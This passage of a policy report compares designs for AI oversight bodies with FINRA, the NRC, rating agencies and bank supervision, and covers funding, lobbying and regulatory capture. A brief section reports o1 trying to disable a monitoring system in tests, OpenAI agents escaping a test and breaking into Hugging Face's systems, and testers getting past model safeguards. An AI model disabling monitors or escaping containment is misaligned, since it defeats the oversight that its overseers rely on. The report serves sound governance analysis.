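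Reputation restrains credit rating agencies to some extent. In 2003 Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison of the Federal Reserve looked for signs that agencies delayed downgrades to please issuers, and found that the agencies seemed to care more about their credibility with investors. But they studied ordinary corporate bonds, where many issuers each pay a little. Frontier AI looks more like the market for mortgage securities, where a few large banks brought repeat business.

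Congress considered a remedy much like Gujarat's. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to rate each new mortgage-backed security and similar products. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

### What would carry over to AI

SB 813's ban on payment by result stops developers from paying directly for a favorable finding. In Gujarat and in the rating business, though, the pressure came mostly from the client's power to hire someone else next time. An auditor with six developers as clients would lose about a sixth of its business if one left, and the other five will know why. The California criteria and the Illinois duty to retain an auditor both leave that choice with the developer.

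Different states already have parts of a better system. Illinois makes audits compulsory, California will designate auditors, and New York can bill developers for official costs. A state that combined these powers could collect the audit fees itself and assign the auditors. If an audit cost $2 million and the state had a quarter of the work rechecked at the same rate, each developer would pay $2.5 million. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered and a negligible share for the largest.

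Assigning auditors at random would be harder than paying them. Random assignment works when many auditors can do the same job, but few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons. Several of those have worked for developers or employ developers' former staff. If perhaps four auditors were qualified and two of them had conflicts of interest, a random draw would be close to officials choosing the auditor, though the company would at least no longer make the choice.

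Repeat checks are in some ways easier in AI than at a factory, because a government tester can run the same questions on the same version of a model, while a factory's smoke is gone by the next day. The law would have to make developers keep that version and give testers access to it. But the engineers in Gujarat could compare each reading with a legal limit. An auditor checking whether a company "considered" its test results has no such limit, and a second auditor could disagree without either being wrong. Gujarat's plants also cut their emissions because the pollution board could impose heavy penalties, up to closing a plant. Illinois would learn from an honest audit what a developer had done wrong, but it would still need a standard stricter than the company's own promises and a penalty large enough to change the developer's behavior.

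## Proposals for an industry-funded AI standards body or an AI commission

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer keeps its own promises. In July 2026, two plans proposed a national body that could apply a common standard instead. Both drew on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

### The Hassabis and Treasury plans

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US-led standards body, overseen by the federal government, in which independent technical experts would review frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take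 part to release a model in the United States. Industry would pay for the staff and the computing power. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also wants the body to be able to slow the industry if needed.

Three days later Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Financial firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, while AI companies wanted predictable rules. Anthropic called June's export controls on its models excessive, and OpenAI said the same of the changes the government had wanted to GPT-5.6. The White House chief of staff had the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed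 it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run.

Neither body exists yet. By mid-September, the Treasury planned for its regulator to report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). That same week, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which was discouraging for both plans. The White House's Super Intelligence Force could still revive one of the plans. Its head, Jay Clayton, knows FINRA well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

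Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's proposal. Their support suggests that the largest developers expect to find the body tolerable, but it doesn't show that the body would be weak. After the events of June, they may have preferred even a strict procedure with a 30-day limit to improvised decisions by officials.

The power to slow the industry would also have a legal advantage. Rivals who agreed to slow down would risk an antitrust case, but a body under close government supervision could probably order the same thing lawfully. The New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' commissions until 1975, and in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision shielded the practice from antitrust law. Stigler listed legally enforced price-fixing among the things industries want from the state, so an AI body would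 need a narrow definition of when it could order a slowdown.

### How FINRA is funded, governed and supervised

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit organisation, but the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm can't escape an inspection by resigning. It has more than 3,000 members, and no single firm pays for much of its work.

FINRA's members provide most of its money through fees, including an annual fee based on their revenue, a fee for each person they register and a Trading Activity Fee on sales of securities. Its own board sets the budget, and approved the one for 2026 at its December meeting (FINRA, 2025). FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating money and restricts their use, which reduces the temptation to fine firms in order to pay salaries.

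Congress therefore has no annual opportunity to threaten FINRA's budget, as Senator Domenici threatened the NRC's. But FINRA's fees are easier to cut than the NRC's. The NRC can use unspent money to lower its fees only if Congress directs it to, whereas FINRA paused its Trading Activity Fee in September through a filing that took effect immediately, according to the SEC's list of FINRA's filings, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*.

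FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 governors. One seat belongs to the chief executive, ten to the industry and the other 11 to 14 to the public. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors (three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large ones) and vote only for candidates from firms of their own size. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. Governors serve three-year terms, but the other governors can remove one early if that person no longer fits the seat's category and staying on would upset the required balance.

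The president neither appoints nor dismisses FINRA's governors, but he appoints the SEC commissioners who supervise them. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject those that need its approval. Mondaq's *The SEC's One-Commissioner Quorum Rule Raises A Larger Question* (2026) reports that a resignation in October left only two of the SEC's five seats filled, both by Republicans. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss either commissioner.

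Being private would not exempt an AI body from this kind of supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, because the court thought a private body probably could not make such a decision alone. If Hassabis's body could keep a model off the American market, a government agency would presumably have to review its refusals, and the president would control that agency.

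### FINRA's request to end its public majority

The public majority goes back to a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to that gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

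The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. It imposed 14 undertakings, including substantial independent representation in the association's governance. These findings come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than any of the NRC episodes, because an official investigation documented both the industry's influence and the weak enforcement.

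On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times. The SEC's list and FINRA's *Rule Filings* confirm that FINRA filed a proposal to amend its by-laws and that the SEC invited comments until 4 December. Neither describes the proposed board, so those details come from the blog.

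The board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, including the chief executive, and the industry would have one or two more seats than the public. A board of 13 would have seven industry governors and five public ones, and a board of 20 would have ten and nine. The industry could also hold a majority on the nominating committee. Industry governors could then choose the candidates for the public seats and outvote the public governors on whether to appoint them. This influence over the public seats may matter more than a margin of one or two votes on the full board.

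FINRA argues that circumstances have changed because it gave up Nasdaq in 2006 and no longer polices a market it owns. Its professional staff decide on enforcement, and independent panels hear the cases. It says that more industry governors would bring in expertise and a wider range of firms, and that the audit committee would keep its public majority. The sale of Nasdaq removed one cause of the 1996 scandal. But firms can press a regulator to be lenient whether or not it owns a market, and FINRA's board already has ten industry members to supply expertise.

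FINRA made the request openly and the SEC can refuse it, so the request isn't capture. FINRA has also asked for relief from the 1996 undertaking on board composition. In July the Council on Foreign Relations essay had cited the public majority on FINRA's board as its answer to conflicts of interest, and little more than three months later FINRA was trying to drop it. If an AI body relied on the same safeguard, Congress could write it into the statute so that only Congress could remove it.

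### A surveillance system moves to the SEC

FINRA and the stock exchanges also share the Consolidated Audit Trail, a surveillance system that records orders and trades across American markets. The SEC ordered it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. According to CNA, an organisation overseen by FINRA operates the system. Investigators use it in cases of insider trading and manipulation.

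The industry has fought for years over the system's cost. Operating expenses reached nearly $250 million a year before recent changes cut them by more than $100 million. A federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on funding. The system has 29 owners, which the SEC says makes it difficult to administer. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the system and pay for it out of its own appropriation, allowing 60 days for comments after publication (SEC, 2026).

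Brokers and investors would still bear much of the cost. As the National Law Review explains, the SEC recovers its appropriation through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which would probably pass them on. But the budget would no longer depend on agreement among 29 owners. As with the NRC, Congress would set the total and the industry would repay it, which would leave the system with the same weakness, that a future Congress could effectively abolish it by refusing to fund it. Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto to which the SEC's present chairman contributed, proposed abolishing the system.

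### Separate money for standards, tools and tests

In their Council on Foreign Relations essay, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept a FINRA-like body but want to split its work into three functions, each with its own structure and finances. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISSI.

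The first function is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested," with funding only from neutral sources outside the industry. The second is building shared testing tools, which developers could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The third is evaluating the models. The functions are split this way because company money does the most harm where it can influence what counts as a pass, and less harm in shared tools that every evaluator uses.

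Neutral money may be hard to find. Some of the largest private donors to AI safety work, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic. That leaves mainly governments, whose money brings political control. But writing specifications needs far less staff and computing power than testing models, so a modest public grant could cover it. The audit trail is a cautionary example for testing, because it was also a shared tool that competing firms paid for and ran together.

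The essay also raises problems that FINRA never had to solve. A body with early access to every leading model would soon hold many national security secrets, making it a target for spies. Allies may not accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. The science of testing these models is not settled. Developers also change models after release, so a certificate from a single 30-day review could soon be out of date.

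### Standards and auditors on the accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to any federal AI agency because the president could dismiss its head. He thinks developers have already set up much of the oversight needed. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test models before release, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But they can't supply independent proof that they followed their procedures. He wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to check compliance.

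His precedent is international accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting standards, and it operated like a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. A new board replaced it in 2001. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

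The design keeps presidents away from the standards, but the standards are still open to political influence. In October 2008, under pressure from the European Union, the board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. Having companies pay their own auditors also caused problems. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid the company's debts, and in 2002 Congress created a separate body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would need a similar inspector, and Congress would have to decide who appointed it.

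Accounting also had generations of shared practice when the club began, while nobody has yet established which test score means a model is dangerous. Gadinis's standard would still improve on the state laws, because a developer could no longer write its own requirements. He overlooks the Commission's power to order a developer to reduce a risk when he claims that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system "almost intact."

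### Sunstein's five-member commission

Other proposals favor a federal agency with real powers. Gadinis reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, while John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wants an office that could block a model's release. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, makes a more detailed proposal in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He uses the NRC as one of his models and prefers five commissioners to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives.

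His commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose fines subject to court review, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It would publish a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. His notes, which he calls preliminary, leave open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should pay for it, two choices that would largely determine how much it resembled the NRC.

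Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, but doubts that Congress can still make it so. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically. That may not deter a president, since Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the NRC even though the law then protected him. Sunstein would also have the commission consult the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the White House budget office in some cases. That makes sense for models with military uses, but it also gives the administration more ways to influence decisions.

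He thinks the commission's rules might generally have to weigh costs against benefits. The NRC's backfit rule shows how such a test can favour the status quo. The cost of delaying a model is fairly easy to estimate, but the chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic is not, so an exception for catastrophic risks would be very important.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

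On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so the accord adds little for them, except that a president could overlook a breach or turn it into a scandal depending on whether he likes the company.

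The pledges on embedded evaluators, outside testers with standing access inside a developer, could achieve more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), along with industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Gadinis reports a precedent for deeper access, in which METR, an independent testing organisation, had a month with unreleased models at four developers in the spring.

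Developers use their newest models internally, including for AI research, before they release them. A model could help someone steal it, or interfere with the training of its successor, before Hassabis's 30-day review began. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice, but embedded evaluators, unlike the NRC's resident inspectors, are there only because the developer agreed to it.

Much therefore depends on the terms of that agreement. A developer that picks and pays its evaluator can replace one who asks awkward questions, as Gujarat's factories could replace their auditors. If the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing, the public may never learn that the two disagreed. A statute could guarantee access for evaluators assigned by a government body, and developers' experience with voluntary schemes would help legislators write it.

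### Continuous supervision

Bank supervisors do more than a resident tester would. They read a bank's internal reports every week, attend meetings, question staff and decide for themselves what to examine next. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Peter Wills, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, in which supervisors could prohibit, delay or reverse the deployment of a model.

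Continuous supervision suits an industry that changes quickly and whose firms could learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without becoming safer. Because it is expensive, it also suits an industry with few firms. Assigning a team of 20 to each of five developers would take 100 supervisors. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $40 million a year, or $8 million per developer if the government charged them equally. The total is four times CAISI's present appropriation and a tiny part of what the developers earn.

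Supervisors can identify a problem and still fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not forced the bank to act quickly enough. Supervision is also more vulnerable to capture than fixed rules are, because the same people meet for years, supervisors have wide discretion, and the confidentiality that encourages companies to be open also hides leniency from outsiders.

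Wills lists remedies from banking and nuclear power, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a firm they supervised, and having other organisations review them. He also recommends examining one issue at several companies at once. This would take few resources with only five developers, and a team used to one company's weak security would see how the others handle security. The waiting period would be the hardest to adopt because, as at the NRC, it would deter recruits.

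Supervisors should also examine a model's inner workings at the developer's offices instead of taking a copy, since each additional copy could be stolen.

### Who would control each design

Congress can guarantee access to models by law, but the president could probably fire the official who enforced that law at will. The designs that limit the president's control rely more on industry money or on developers' consent. The table lists the main terms of each design, with FINRA for comparison.

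| Design | Who pays | Who sets the budget | Who appoints and dismisses | Who writes the standards | Who guarantees access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA today | Brokerage firms | Its board | Firms elect some governors, the board appoints the public ones | FINRA, under SEC review | Law and membership rules |
| Hassabis's body | Developers | Its board, if it copied FINRA | Unsettled, under federal oversight | The body, with agencies and national laboratories | Developers at first, later a condition of US release |
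| Treasury plan | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Probably officials under the president | AI and financial firms jointly, with government | Undecided in July |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Neutral funders for standards, developers for shared tools | Separate for each function | Separate for each function | A body with no industry money | A guarantee that replaces developers' discretion |
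| Gadinis, on the accounting model | Industry, through a foundation | The foundation | The foundation, with a veto for regulators | An independent board | A legal duty to have an audit |
| Sunstein's commission | Taxpayers or AI companies | Probably Congress | President and Senate, with dismissal probably at will | The commission | Law |
| White House accord | Developers, presumably | Developers | President names an overseer | Mostly developers | Developers |
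| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Developers, unless a law says otherwise | Developers and evaluators | Developers |
| Continuous supervision | Usually the supervised firms | Congress or the supervisor | Government | The supervisor | Law |

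## Where the cases agree, and where AI differs from nuclear power

Companies and politicians can influence a regulator through money, written rules, people and political appointments. The table rates the evidence that each channel changed what a body did or what a law required. "Strong" means documents, official findings or first-hand accounts connect the channel to a change. "Weak" means the channel was open but nobody has traced a decision to it, and "absent" means the public record shows nothing. A strong rating doesn't prove capture, because a politician may have used the channel.

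| Case | Money | Written rules | People | Political appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Strong: lighter enforcement followed a senator's budget threat | Strong: the 2012 guidance kept an assumption the industry wanted | Weak: Merrifield voted while looking for work | Strong: new commissioners decided the 2019 vote |
| UK AISI | Absent: taxpayers fund its tests | Absent: it writes no binding rules | Weak: many senior staff came from developers | Weak: ministers choose its leaders and its remit |
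| CAISSI | Absent: taxpayers fund it | Absent: it writes no binding rules | Weak: its first director later joined Anthropic | Strong: the White House removed a director after four days |
| State laws and the EU code | Weak: developers lobbied, but governors had other reasons to agree | Strong: in three states a developer mostly answers to its own framework | Absent | Absent |
| FINRA, the model for a US AI body | Weak: its members pay for it | Absent | Strong: the SEC found that dealers had swayed its predecessor | Absent: its board and members choose the governors |

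In both nuclear power and AI, there is strong evidence of influence on regulators through written rules and political appointments. Industry did much of the rule writing. NEI drafted the guidance that plants followed after Fukushima, and American AI developers draft the frameworks that state law then holds them to. Money and appointments have also changed what regulators do, but that pressure came from a senator and from presidents.

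Political pressure on the NRC has also grown in less visible ways. For decades the agency was exempt from the review that the White House budget office gives most federal rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains that the NRC's rules need specialised expertise, that errors could have serious consequences and that the public has to trust the result. Trump ended the exemption in February 2025. *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the commissioners were facing their second congressional hearing within a few weeks, after Nieh had tried to reassure lawmakers that the agency was not losing its independence. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a non-profit that supports changes to licensing, warned that the rewrite of the NRC's rules must not reduce public confidence in the agency.

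The weak ratings for people may reflect the available evidence as much as the regulators themselves. NEI's drafts and the state laws are public documents, while a conversation about a job usually leaves no public trace. Merrifield's job search became known in detail only because an Inspector General investigated it. The evidence is strong for FINRA's predecessor, which the SEC had spent years investigating.

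### Two studies of influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gave an early account of these channels of industry influence in AI. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. The team excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

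Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

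Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about Stigler's main concern, strict rules that keep rivals out. Only three discussed how regulation affects competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Carpenter and Moss's test begins with a stated model of the public interest. That model is easier to define for the NRC, whose statute centres on public health and safety, than for AI regulators, which have no agreed purpose yet.

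The study collected opinions from a small group when no government was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, and Wei's list may have prompted some of the answers. But one of the interviewees' warnings has held up well. Some feared that companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish and follow documents of that kind. The legislature began from the industry's draft, as the NRC staff did in 2012, though it may simply have thought the existing documents were a sensible place to start.

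Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture, in which companies influence a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After they removed form letters, attached reports and comments shorter than two pages, 2,664 comments remained. They counted the sources each comment cited, adjusting for its length.

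Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited fewer. Government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters made 54.8 per cent of these self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

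These results count against the idea that companies capture AI regulators by flooding public consultations with evidence. They also fit Wei's interviews, in which only one person mentioned such flooding. But Tran and colleagues could not measure whether officials followed what they read, and a company that can brief an official in person may not need to cite evidence in a written submission. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations, much as reactor owners leave guidance to NEI.

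Research on other agencies is mixed. Tran and colleagues review studies, some of which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### The technical lead

Reactor designers have always known more about their designs than the government does, but Congress gave the NRC the means to check their work. The 1974 act that created the agency requires it to have a research office, and the commissioners appoint the office's director, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

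The NRC's research office maintains its own computer codes, which simulate how a reactor behaves in an accident. Suppose a company submits a simulation showing that its fuel would stay cool enough after a large pipe broke. NRC staff can model the same design with their own code and check whether the fuel's metal casing stays below the legal limit, which is 2,200°F for most American reactors. If the results differ, the staff know what to ask about.

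The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* page describes several other tools. The SAPHIRE program estimates how likely different combinations of equipment failures are to damage a reactor's core, and MACCS estimates the health and economic effects of a release of radioactive material. The office also studies operating events at every plant for signs of a near miss and trains inspectors on full control-room simulators.

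This independence has limits. The office does joint research with the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, and its models depend partly on data from licensees. A good code can't correct a false report, such as the one FirstEnergy gave about Davis-Besse. The law also leaves the commissioners wide discretion over what the office studies, and a 2026 reorganisation classes it as a support office. Commissioners who wanted faster licensing could therefore legally cut back the research most likely to slow it down.

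AI testers have nothing like these codes, because nobody can yet calculate from a model's design how it will behave. They have to run the model, and for the most advanced models that means asking the developer. They depend on developers in four ways:

- **The model.** The developer usually decides which version a tester sees, when, and for how long.
- **Computing power.** A tester normally runs the model on the developer's computers or on a cloud service the developer has chosen. Wei's interviewees said that academics often collaborate with companies because universities lack the computing resources for research on large models.
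- **Information.** The developer knows what went into the training data and what its own tests showed. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.
- **Staff.** Many of the best testers learned their trade at a developer.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The NRC's codes let its staff produce their own numbers. AI institutes can do the same, but only for the models they are allowed to run.

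Outside testers have still found serious problems. UK AISI got past the safeguards of every model it tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, reported that in about 5 per cent of runs of one test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring system that stood in the way of its assigned goal. OpenAI published the finding when it released the model.

Despite their technical lead, developers also don't always know what their systems are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) recounts. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200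 agents had taken part. The outside investigation added a good deal to OpenAI's account, but presumably only because OpenAI shared its records.

### Budgets and revenue

The budgets of AI testers are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they test. For nuclear power, the comparable revenue would be about $31.2 billion a year, assuming American reactors sell the roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours they generate at a wholesale price of 4 cents each.

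The revenue of two developers is enough for a comparison with AI. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the combined $105 billion is an estimate, and the Anthropic figure comes from one unnamed source.

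| Body | Annual budget | Revenue of the firms | Budget per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2026 fiscal year | $971.5 million | $31.2 billion | $31,100 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | £66 million ($88.6 million) | $105 billion | $844 |
| CAISSI, 2026 | $10 million | $105 billion | $95 |

By this measure, the NRC has more than 300 times as much money as CAISSI. If electricity sold for 6 cents, the NRC's figure would fall to about $20,800, still more than 200 times CAISSI's. Adding Google, Microsoft and xAI would make the AI figures even lower.

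The ratio shows how unequal the two sides are, but not how much an AI regulator needs. The NRC inspects 95 large reactors and also regulates hospitals, waste and industrial gauges. Wills's plan for continuous supervision of five developers would cost about $40 million a year on the assumptions used earlier, or $381 per $1 million of these two companies' revenue. Developers could pay for far better supervision than they have now with a very small share of their revenue.

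The NRC's budget rose from $944.1 million in 2025, but the administration has proposed $892.3 million for 2027, about 8 per cent less than in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026).

### Market power and lobbying

In 1998 more than 40 utilities ran American reactors. Most utilities sell power in one region, many at prices a state commission must approve, and none can move a reactor abroad. They also share an interest in each other's safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. After Three Mile Island the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and gives each a confidential grade.

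A handful of frontier developers sell similar products worldwide, and they can keep a product out of a market whose rules they dislike. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new version of its Llama model in the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. A regulator that makes strict demands has to worry that the company will leave and a foreign rival will gain. A nuclear utility can only threaten to close its plant, and would lose its investment if it did.

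Developers also spend heavily on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for advanced AI, each set a quarterly record for federal lobbying between July and September 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. But the filings add up to $5.79 million: $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two used the lobbying law's.

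The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology firm. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly as much as in earlier years. Over the same period, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put the two companies' combined second-quarter spending at $3.17 million. Their third-quarter filings total $3.64 million, 15 per cent more.

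CAISSI's appropriation works out at $2.5 million a quarter, less than half of what Meta alone spent on lobbyists. Election spending is larger still. An opinion piece, Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, puts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' spending on the 2026 midterm elections at over half a billion dollars, including more than $200 million from cryptocurrency firms.

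None of these sums proves that a company got what it wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing lists the subjects a company raised, but not which side it took. Anthropic's filing mentions export controls, children's online safety and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's includes security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for rivals who share information. Some of the companies favour more oversight, according to POGO, and OpenAI has asked for a better-funded CAISSI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore went too far when he said in the same POGO article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The spending does show that developers can afford to lobby on every one of the at least 99 AI bills in Congress.

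### Speed, licences and national security

The NRC's new schedule allows up to 18 months for a decision on a reactor that may run for 40 years or more. A frontier developer can replace its leading model several times in 18 months. Officials therefore have to act on research that has not yet passed peer review. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 41.9 per cent of the citations to research articles were to such preprints, and every type of commenter used them.

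The speed of AI development could make capture easier or harder. When the NRC staff had less than six months to write their 2012 guidance, they built on NEI's draft, and an AI regulator may face deadlines like that all the time. But a concession a developer wins this year may not matter for next year's models, so the developer would have to win it again. Carpenter and Moss count a shift as capture only if it is consistent or repeated, which is harder to achieve when the rules keep changing.

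Dickinson thinks the speed of AI development is a reason not to write special AI laws. Legislators have to guess where the technology is going, and the procedures for changing a rule are so slow that it goes out of date. Agencies then fall back on informal guidance, which gets less public scrutiny. Parts of the NRC's history support him, including the backfit rule and the agency's reliance on guidance. He would instead let courts apply general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. That works well when a victim can sue and the company can pay, but damages could not make up for an epidemic that a model had helped to start.

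The lack of a licence requirement for AI models may matter even more than speed. A company can't start a reactor until the NRC agrees, so the company has to resolve any doubts the staff have, and delay costs it money. In the United States a developer can generally release a model when it likes. An official with doubts must find a legal power to act, and the developer benefits from delay. The government did use export controls to block Anthropic's models in June 2026, but without the published standards and hearings that an NRC licence involves.

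Companies also have less reason to capture an AI testing institute, because it has no licences to grant. They have more reason to focus on the legislature, which decides whether there will be a regulator with real powers. Wei's interviewees likewise talked mostly about the content of AI policy and far less about how officials would enforce it, and none thought companies were trying to shape how regulators were structured. That may have changed, since developers have now published their own plans for a regulator.

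Companies also use national security to argue against regulation. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warned policymakers that rules would make the United States lose its race with China. Nuclear power began under similar pressure, but Congress could later move civilian safety regulation out of the agency that built the weapons, because power reactors and warheads are different products. The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to separate, because the same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign government's computers.

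Security concerns do not always help developers, since they also gave the government its reason for export controls and make official testers with access to secret information more useful. Their clearer effect is to give the president more decisions and keep more of the evidence secret. That strengthens political control and makes any favour to a company harder to detect.

### Ways in which AI may be easier to oversee

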